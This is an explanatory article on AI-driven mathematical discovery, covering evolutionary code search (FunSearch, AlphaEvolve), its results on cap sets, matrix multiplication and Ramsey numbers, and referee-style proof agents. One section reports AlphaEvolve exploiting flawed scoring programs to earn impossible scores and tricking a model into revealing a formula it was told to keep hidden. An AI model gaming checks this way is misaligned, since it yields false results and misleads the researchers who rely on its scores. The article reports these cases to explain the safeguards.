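# Automated mathematical discovery: how AI agents experiment, search for proofs and write up results

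## What would it take for a machine to discover mathematics?

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to find new mathematics, such as a theorem, a proof of an old conjecture, or an object that people had looked for without success. Mathematicians have used computers to search for patterns since the 1960s, and in 1976 two of them used one to finish proving the four color theorem, which is about coloring maps. The dominant systems now run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2026 they settled several questions that had been open for decades or longer, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.

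### Open problems and what answers them

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer in the literature. One that stayed open until August 2026 concerns Hadamard matrices. These are square grids of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions, as in this grid of order 4 (four rows, four columns):

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
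+ - - +
```

You can check in a minute that each of the six pairs of rows matches in two places. Beyond orders 1 and 2, only multiples of 4 can work, and mathematicians suspect that every multiple of 4 does. Yet nobody could write down such a grid for order 668, the smallest case in doubt since 2005. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 12 August 2026, three people working with Anthropic's model Claude announced grids for all twelve orders below 2000 that were still missing, including 668.

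Such a grid is a construction, an explicit object whose existence settles a question. The suspicion about every multiple of 4 is a conjecture. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) uses that word for a statement that people believe but have not proved in all cases. The new grids leave the conjecture open because infinitely many orders remain.

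A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is always even. A counterexample is a single case in which a conjecture fails, and it is enough to disprove the conjecture. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who stopped there might conjecture that it always does. But at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41 and therefore not prime.

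Trial and error can turn up a construction or a counterexample, which a short computation then confirms. A statement about all numbers or all knots needs a proof, and there is no guarantee that one can be found. AI systems first did well on competition problems, which always have a solution within a fixed syllabus. Liu points out that an open problem may need methods nobody has invented, or may even be undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it.

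Two collections of open problems are used to measure these systems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician, posed questions in papers and letters and offered prizes for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to gather them on a website in 2023, at first for private use. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite things) or graph theory (the study of networks), fields that have been easier for language models than others. Problem 1196, for instance, concerns the possible size of primitive sets, collections such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another.

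Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts the site's database on 17 October 2026, when it listed 1,221 problems, 645 of them open. Of the 576 resolved problems, 336 ended in a proof and 139 in a disproof, so a system that tries only to prove things would miss a good share of the answers. Some of the problems are central to whole subfields, while many, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort once somebody tried. "Open" means only that the site's editors know of no solution. Between January 2024 and August 2025 they changed 111 problems from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

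The Millennium Prize Problems form a much shorter and more even list. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as seven classic questions that had gone unsolved for many years. The institute presented them in Paris on 24 May 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. One of them, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, anyone can check that a proposed route visits each city on a list exactly once, but finding such a route may be very hard. The list also includes the Riemann hypothesis, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) followed the announcement of its proof that November.

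### The research loop

Answering a question that somebody else has posed is one part of mathematical research. The whole runs in a loop:

*choose a question → experiment → guess → prove → check → write up → choose a new question*

Mathematical discovery could start with a question, such as whether the number of faces on a solid with flat faces and no dents depends on its numbers of corners and edges. The experiment is to count them. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, a triangular pyramid has 4, 6 and 4, and an octahedron has 6, 12 and 8. These counts suggest that faces = edges − corners + 2. This is Euler's formula, which Davies and colleagues use as a toy example of a rule that a program could recover from data alone. The counts do not prove the formula, because a pattern can hold in many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for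 n = 40. Somebody still has to find an argument that covers all such solids, and somebody has to check it. A written account then lets others build on the result.

The arrows also run backwards. A counterexample sends the researcher back to guess again, and a gap in the argument reopens the proof.

Liu divides the stages slightly differently and adds two after a correct proof, understanding why it works and applying it elsewhere. The systems Liu helped to build cover only problem solving and verification. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey co-authored by the mathematician Terence Tao, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also count choosing questions and inventing definitions as research. On that view, a machine that discovered mathematics unaided would have to complete the whole cycle. A machine that proves a statement chosen by a person does something narrower, even if the proof is impressive,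 so they ask evaluators to consider human interventions as well as the final result.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*unbelievable* might split into *un*, *believ* and *able*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Mathematically, the model is a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Computer programs and formal proofs are also text, so the same model can write them.

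A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Liu gives the standard definition as agent = model + harness, where the harness is everything except the model. If the model's output contains a request, in an agreed format, for a literature search on some kind of algebraic ring, the harness runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The same mechanism lets an agent run a program or submit a proof to a checker. In Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems, for example, each agent has a computer algebra system, an offline collection of mathematics papers, up to 72 hours of working time and $300 worth of computing per problem.

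A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and days of work on a hard problem produce more than fits. The designers of a harness therefore have to decide what the model sees at each step, what to save in files as notes, and how several agents share the work. Liu considers these decisions central and offers a second definition of a harness, as a system for managing context.

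### Three kinds of check

Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and agents can produce candidate answers faster than people can read them. How far people can trust an answer depends on how it is checked, and the form of the answer determines which checks are possible.

For a construction, a scoring program is enough. It takes a candidate and returns a number saying how good it is. For Hadamard matrices, it could count the pairs of rows that match in the wrong number of places, so a falling count shows that the search is getting closer and zero means success. Evolutionary code search, the method of Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, relies on these graded scores. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, and the scores determine which are kept. But a score applies only to the candidate being tested, so it can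 confirm a new record but cannot show that no better object exists or prove a statement about infinitely many cases.

A formal proof is one written in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. The software for this is a proof assistant, and most of the AI systems use one called Lean. The fact about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
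    Even (a + b) := ha.add_odd hb
```

The text before `:=` states that if the integers a and b are both odd, then a + b is even. The text after it is the proof, which here only cites a result from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean. Mathlib covers much of an undergraduate degree and a substantial amount of graduate material. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of who or what proposed the steps, so an unreliable language model can safely propose them.

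According to Jiang and colleagues, the kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. If someone carelessly typed `a + a` for `a + b`, the kernel would accept a proof of that too, and the theorem would be true but nearly worthless. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematical prose into a formal language, increases this risk because a mistranslated statement can still compile and have a proof. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and judge whether it says what the people who posed the problem meant. Formal proofs can also be enormous. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that came to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the written proof could rely on a deep theorem that the library did not yet contain.

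Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose need a reader to check them. A good human reader can also judge things that a scoring program or a kernel cannot, such as whether the question was worth asking, whether the answer is new, and whether the argument explains anything. But reading is slow, and readers miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a widely acclaimed proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later.

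AI readers can also miss errors in proofs. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checking with three AI systems found no error in the draft. OSVerify, an agent that proposes possible errors and then tests whether each is real, found one while running on an older model than the strongest of the three. Liu helped write both the proof and OSVerify, so the comparison is not neutral, but the twelve rounds that missed the error are evidence of the weakness even without it.

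### Computer-assisted mathematics before 2023

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of them could occur in such a map. Humans devised the strategy, and the computer checked the cases. Some mathematicians would not accept a proof that no person could read through, and the argument went on for years. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote out a proof in the proof assistant Coq, which removed the need to trust the programs that had checked the individual cases.

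A program found the decisive argument in the Robbins problem. Herbert Robbins had conjectured in the 1930s that three laws are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" (written +) and "not" (written n). Two of the laws say that order and grouping do not matter in a sum, and the third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. In the early 1980s S. Winker proved by hand that the conjecture would follow if there were always two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP, a program written at Argonne National Laboratory, assumed that no such pair exists and derived equations until it reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days. In *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, McCune (1996) warned that "proofs found by programs are always questionable", so he used a second program to rebuild the proof in full detail and a third, very simple one to check it. Lean's kernel also relies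 on the idea of checking proofs with a simple program.

Davies and colleagues, a team of DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, used machine learning at an earlier point in the loop. They suspected a link between the geometry of knots and their algebra, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature of a knot, an algebraic quantity usually written σ, from a large set of geometric measurements. The network did well enough to suggest that a link existed. The team then measured how strongly its output responded to each input, and three measurements stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that |2σ − slope| is always less than c₁ · vol + c₂, where vol is the volume of the knot and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets agreed with them. The conjecture was false all the same, as the team discovered by building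 counterexamples, and what they finally proved brings in a further measurement, the injectivity radius inj:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

The network had pointed to the measurements that mattered. People did the rest: they framed the conjecture, refuted it, and proved the corrected version.

Liu regards the programs of the first period, including EQP, as more or less brute force, doing faster what a person with enough time could have done. Learned models choose better where to look, but until recently they too searched a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, with an automatic check on every candidate. An agent given only the statement of a problem can test small cases, look up papers, write a program, start a proof, abandon it and try another route. Liu admits that the line between clever search and real intelligence is debatable. The practical difference is that every equation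 EQP derived followed from earlier ones by a fixed rule, whereas a paragraph in an agent's proof can be plausible but false, and detecting the error takes a careful reader or a translation into Lean.

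## How does evolutionary code search find new constructions?

Google DeepMind first applied evolutionary code search to established open problems in 2023 with FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe its design in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

### The loop

A person begins by writing the scoring program and a starting program, which can be as crude as one that returns the same number for every input. The system then repeats five steps:

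1. It samples a few good programs from a database of earlier attempts. FunSearch takes two.
2. It pastes them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, under names such as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the opening line of a function named `priority_v2`, and the language model continues the text by writing that function.
3. It runs the new program on a set of inputs and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid.
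4. The scoring program rates each output, and the system combines the ratings into one score, for instance by averaging.
5. The new program enters the database with its score.

Two example programs gave better results than one, and further examples added little. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that the model can find a pattern across several programs and extend it.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, because a database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program, and the search would stall once no small change to that program helped. From time to time, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor system, can also use MAP-Elites. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic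 Encryption on TPUs* (2026), MAP-Elites balances scores against variety in traits such as program length and complexity, so an unusual program can stay in the database even if others score higher.

FunSearch used a fast code-writing model rather than a stronger, slower one, with no extra training on the problems. It generated about a million programs to reach its results. A typical setup ran 15 copies of the model and used 150 processors to score the programs.

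### A worked example: cap sets

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Three digits add up to a multiple of 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different. So 001, 011 and 021 cannot appear together, because their first digits are all 0, their second digits are 0, 1 and 2, and their third digits are all 1. In the card game Set, the 81 cards correspond to the vectors of length 4, and players look for these triples. The open problem is how large a cap set can be for vectors of length n.

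FunSearch did not evolve lists of vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed builder and let the model rewrite only one function inside it, which gives every vector a priority. In simplified form:

```
def build_cap_set(n):
    cap = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if can_be_added(v, cap):
            cap.append(v)
    return cap
```

The greedy builder considers vectors from highest to lowest priority, adds each one the rule allows, and never revisits a choice. The result is a valid cap set whatever the priorities are, and its size is the score.

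Suppose every vector has the same priority and the builder goes through them in dictionary order: 000, 001, 002, 010 and so on. It accepts 000 and 001. It rejects 002, because 000, 001 and 002 add up to 003, which is zero modulo 3. Two short arguments show that it ends up with exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s.

First, vectors made only of 0s and 1s never conflict. Three vectors add up to zero only if their digits in each position are all the same or all different. Three different digits would have to include a 2, so the three vectors would have to be identical.

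Second, the builder rejects every vector v that contains a 2. Let a be v with each 2 changed to 0, and let b be v with each 2 changed to 1. Where v has a 2, the digits of a, b and v are 0, 1 and 2, and elsewhere all three digits are equal, so a + b + v is zero. Both a and b come before v in dictionary order and contain only 0s and 1s, so the builder has already added them.

The builder therefore collects 2ⁿ vectors, which is 8 for n = 3 and 256 for n = 8. (FunSearch's own builder breaks ties in reverse order, so its trivial starting program collects the vectors of 1s and 2s, also 2ⁿ of them.)

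For n = 3 the best possible size is 9, and a one-line change to the priority function reaches it:

```
def priority(v):
    return 1 if v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3 else 0
```

This puts nine vectors first in the queue: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of them add up to zero modulo 3, so they form a cap set, and the score rises from 8 to 9. If three did, each of the first two digits would have to be the same in all three vectors or take the values 0, 1 and 2. At least one must vary, because the last digit is the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3. A digit that stays the same adds a multiple of 3 to the sum of the three last digits, and a digit that varies adds 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, which is 2 modulo 3. The last digits therefore add up to 2 or 1 modulo 3, not 0. The loop searches for rewrites like this in dimensions where nobody knows the formula in advance.

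| Length n | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All priorities equal | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before 2023 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Pairing every vector in the best cap set for n = 6 with each of the four vectors in the best one for n = 2 gives a cap set of 448 vectors for n = 8. The previous record of 496 came from a more complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch reached 512 without any instructions on how to combine them. Its program makes a series of odd-looking adjustments to each vector's priority, such as multiplying it by 1.5 if the second digit equals the last. The researchers worked out by hand what the adjustments did and rewrote the set as four families of 128 vectors.

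The researchers also used FunSearch to improve the lower bound on the cap set capacity. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the limit of the n-th root of cₙ as n grows. The vectors of 0s and 1s form a cap set, so the capacity is at least 2, and an earlier proof shows that it is at most 2.756. An existing theorem turns certain finite sets, called admissible sets, into cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed from the code that the set had a symmetry, restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and reached 2.2202, the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years.

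### Why search among programs?

A program can be much shorter than the object it builds. For example, a few lines of code generate the 237,984 vectors in the admissible set behind the bound of 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that most interesting objects have structure, so favouring short programs directs the search towards them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares evolutionary code search with ordinary local search, which might start from a random network and add or remove one link at a time. Local search often gets stuck on a messy network that no single change improves. Many such networks have no short description, so a search over programs rarely visits them.

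Their comparison also shows a weakness of AlphaEvolve, since a call to a language model takes far longer than changing one link. When scoring is quick, an ordinary search can test millions of candidates in the meantime. The team, which includes Terence Tao, therefore usually ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the model thus starts a large amount of fast computation. Programs that make large changes tend to do best early on and programs that refine details do best later, so the final construction is often the work of several programs in sequence.

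### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. FunSearch evolves one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve can spend hours scoring one program, puts more background into its prompts, and benefits from stronger models. It needs thousands of model calls, while FunSearch used millions.

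AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses 8 multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that uses 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The system evolved a numerical optimizer that searches for such methods by adjusting their coefficients, and the successful version took 15 rewrites.

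Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices. For N × N matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as N^2.792 with the new method and N^2.807 with Strassen's. A contributor to *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, pointed out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work on blocks. A 47-multiplication method that does work on blocks also existed, for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

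Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a symmetry that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational coefficients, which works wherever 1 + 1 is not 0. Li, Wang and Hu then described a family of 48-multiplication methods. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that every member is a dead end for a popular local search, which trades pieces between two multiplications that share a factor. Nobody has found a method with 47 multiplications in this setting. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), all 400 attempts to train a neural network to find one failed, though that is only weak evidence that none exists.

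### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported the failures along with the successes. Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction, and in several it found a better one. A selection:

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
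|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Points on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass two turns of a corridor | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
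| Numbers modulo 205, no two of which differ by a square | 12 | 12 |
| Length of a ±1 sequence whose sums over terms d, 2d, 3d, … stay within ±2 | 1,160 | 380 |

For the grid problem, earlier researchers had guessed from smaller grids that 112 points should be possible, but they failed to find such an arrangement in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with advice from the team about the likely shape of the answer. It clearly failed on the problem in the last row, getting only a third of the way to the known optimum even with a hint.

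Records of this kind do not last long. For one question about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and two later papers reached 1.1730 and 1.1731 with methods closer to the original mathematics. AlphaEvolve also raised a bound on functions combined with themselves from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. When AlphaEvolve's team then let it run longer, it began to use gradients as well and reached 0.961. The largest conceivable value is 1.

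AlphaEvolve also searched for counterexamples to well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials, and found none. In one experiment, the researchers believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and they used AlphaEvolve to rule out all the others. It could not rule out a thin strip of them. The researchers had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved.

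### Asking for a formula that works for every n

Most of these results are for a single value of n. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, a program has to work for any n, and its score is an average over many values. The hope is that the model will infer a general pattern from good solutions for small n and write it down.

Researchers tested AlphaEvolve on an old puzzle that asks how far a stack of n blocks, each one unit long, can extend past the edge of a table. The answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. They disguised the puzzle by presenting it only as a scoring function, and AlphaEvolve produced the right formula after one or two rounds. Since the formula is famous, the model may have recognized it.

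AlphaEvolve was tested on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. When n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, which is 2,112 tiles for n = 2025. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, the only sizes that counted towards its score, but its results for other sizes were uneven. It cannot prove that no better tiling exists, which is the harder half of the problem. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, for infinitely many sizes. Other AI systems could then prove these constructions correct.

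A pattern over a range of sizes can also mislead. In one experiment with arithmetic modulo primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets seemed to beat a known growth rate. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would vanish for larger ones.

### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers to each other. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. A party of 60 with no three mutual acquaintances and no thirteen mutual strangers would prove that R(3, 13) is at least 61, so one such example is enough to raise a lower bound.

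*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise nine lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. Five rose by one, including R(3, 13) from 60 to 61, and the largest gain took R(4, 19) from 213 to 219. The system also matched every Ramsey number whose exact value is known. Almost all earlier bounds for small cases came from specially written search programs that each produced a handful of results, whereas here one system wrote all the search programs. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (October 2026) added the bounds R(6, 8) ≥ 135 and R(8, 10) ≥ 345.

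The same three researchers had already used AlphaEvolve to study how hard it is to solve optimization problems even approximately. A proof in that field often relies on a small finite structure. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) explain in *AI as a research partner* that putting a better structure into the same proof gives a stronger theorem for problems of every size. Admissible sets similarly let a finite construction give a result about infinitely many cases of the cap set problem.

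### When programs exploit the scoring

The search favors whatever raises the score, even if it does so by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that made a certain integral as large as possible. The computer estimated the integral by sampling the function at many points, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that made the estimate inaccurate and earned impossibly high scores.

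AlphaEvolve exploited a subtler flaw in the scoring program when it was asked how few triangles a network can have, given its share of all possible links. It had to return 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart of links against triangles. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true boundary bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line there passes through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of this impossible region as they could, and its score beat the proven optimum. The team fixed this by joining the points only in ways that a theorem allows, and the search then converged to the right curve.

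In a third experiment, the programs could question a cheap language model that had a hidden formula and instructions not to reveal it. The best programs came to trick the model into quickly revealing the formula, until the team restricted its answers to yes and no.

Cap sets and Ramsey networks are safe from rounding errors, because checking them takes only whole numbers. Geometry and analysis need more care, and the researchers used several remedies:

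- For one inequality they kept a fast scoring program that used ordinary rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that worked with exact fractions.
- For the touching spheres they accepted tiny overlaps, below about 10⁻²⁰ in total, because a theorem guarantees an exact arrangement nearby.
- For the solid in the corridor they estimated a volume of 1.84 but claimed only 1.81, the part they could show never touches the walls.

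Interval arithmetic is a more general safeguard. The computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so the true value always lies between them. If even the worst case satisfies the condition, the result is rigorous. Georgiev and colleagues recommend this check for their new spherical designs, which are sets of points that can replace a whole sphere when averaging. They accepted designs with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left certification to later work, so the designs are candidates for now.

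### Does the evolution matter?

Several groups have built open versions of these systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, presents a version of FunSearch meant for mathematicians. Open code lets researchers test which parts of these systems are necessary.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds and shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and a budget of $20 per problem, on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the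 second did so on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably used far more computing and expert advice.

The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. Results from a $20 budget are also weak evidence about long runs. On the touching spheres, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had 593. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets, so the design of the loop can make a difference. Both rivals are also evolutionary systems, so this comparison doesn't show how plain repetition would have done.

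Gideoni and colleagues make a stronger case that the way people pose the problem matters more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Georgiev and colleagues switched to a different family of polynomials for the same inequality, and AlphaEvolve's bound fell from 0.3521 to 0.3216. By then, mathematicians working without AlphaEvolve had announced a bound of 0.3102.

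The simple methods still use a language model to write programs and a scoring program to pick the best one. The comparison casts doubt on the elaborate selection between these steps, at least for short runs.

### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for a problem to suit their search method: a fast scoring program, a score that reflects partial progress, and a candidate program in which one part can evolve while the rest stays fixed. They say theorem proving doesn't qualify because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof.

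Whether the search can make partial progress often depends on how the score is defined. One of the 67 problems asks how many infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch would give no credit for cylinders that nearly touch, so the team instead measured how far each pair was from touching. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement of seven cylinders, accurate to about 10⁻²³, in two hours. With eight it never got the error below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit.

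*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report only a few hours per problem, perhaps because mathematicians had already stated many of their problems as numbers to maximize or minimize.

Even on suitable problems, the method can raise a lower bound but never lower an upper one. Georgiev and colleagues found it strongest on problems that yield to a combination of standard ideas nobody has had time to find, and they advise against it for problems that need a deep new insight. They suggest using it to sort large collections of conjectures, labelling the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". According to Google DeepMind (2026), Tao now uses it in a similar way, to "quickly test potential inequalities for counterexamples" before looking for a proof.

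## How do agents find proofs in ordinary mathematical language?

Agents that write proofs in ordinary prose rely on written criticism to improve them. One agent drafts a proof, another lists its mistakes as a journal referee would, and the first revises until the referee has no objections left. These agents use criticism because evolutionary code search needs a score for every attempt, and nobody has a good way to score a half-finished proof.

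### The author and the referee

Rethlas, an open-source system from a team based mainly at Peking University, is a plain version of this loop. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe its two agents, a generation agent and a verification agent. They work as follows:

1. The generation agent writes a blueprint, a file laid out like a paper. It contains a series of lemmas (smaller statements that lead up to the main one), each with a proof, and ends with the original theorem, word for word.
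2. The verification agent starts with an empty context. It sees the blueprint and the references, but none of the reasoning that produced them.
3. It returns a report with a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repairs.
4. If the report lists no critical errors and no gaps, the loop stops. Otherwise the generation agent revises the blueprint and submits it again.

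Suppose the theorem is that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 24, as in 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 360. In a first blueprint, the agent might show that the product is a multiple of 4 and of 6, and conclude that it is a multiple of 4 × 6. That is a critical error, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24.

In a second blueprint, the agent might argue that one of the four numbers is a multiple of 3 and that two of them are consecutive even numbers, whose product is a multiple of 8. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, the product of all four numbers is a multiple of 24. Every step is true, but the blueprint doesn't explain why the product of the two even numbers is a multiple of 8, so the report lists a gap. A third version passes because it adds that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4.

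The generation agent keeps its context from round to round, so partial progress and dead ends carry over. The verification agent starts afresh each time because Liu argues that authors tend to believe their own proofs and that asking a model to check its own work removes few errors. The verification agent looks for skipped steps and for unused assumptions, which may mean that part of the argument is missing. It also looks up each cited theorem to check that it exists and applies, and that its terms have the same meaning in the source.

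The generation agent has written instructions modelled on how mathematicians work: try a simple example, look for a counterexample, split the goal into smaller ones, work out why several attempts failed. It chooses among them as it goes. It can also query Matlas, a search engine that takes a mathematical statement and returns the published statements closest to it in meaning. The current version covers 8.51 million statements from journals and textbooks. Rethlas blocks literature searches in every other round so that the agent alternates between learning from earlier work and trying its own ideas.

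*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that splits the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a solution that passes the verifier becomes the final output. One that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser, and one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator for a new attempt. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which spares researchers from reading failed attempts. It found four solutions on its own when tested on 700 open Erdős problems.

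Feng and colleagues, quoted in InfoQ (2026), concede that Aletheia is still "more prone to errors than human experts" and tends to misinterpret ambiguous questions. A referee may not catch a misreading, because if it reads the question the same way, it will approve a sound proof of the wrong statement.

### Proofs too long for one draft

A single loop works on one approach at a time. In every round the generation agent rereads the whole blueprint, including the proofs of lemmas it only needs to cite. Adding more writing agents doesn't help, because they cannot safely edit the same file at once.

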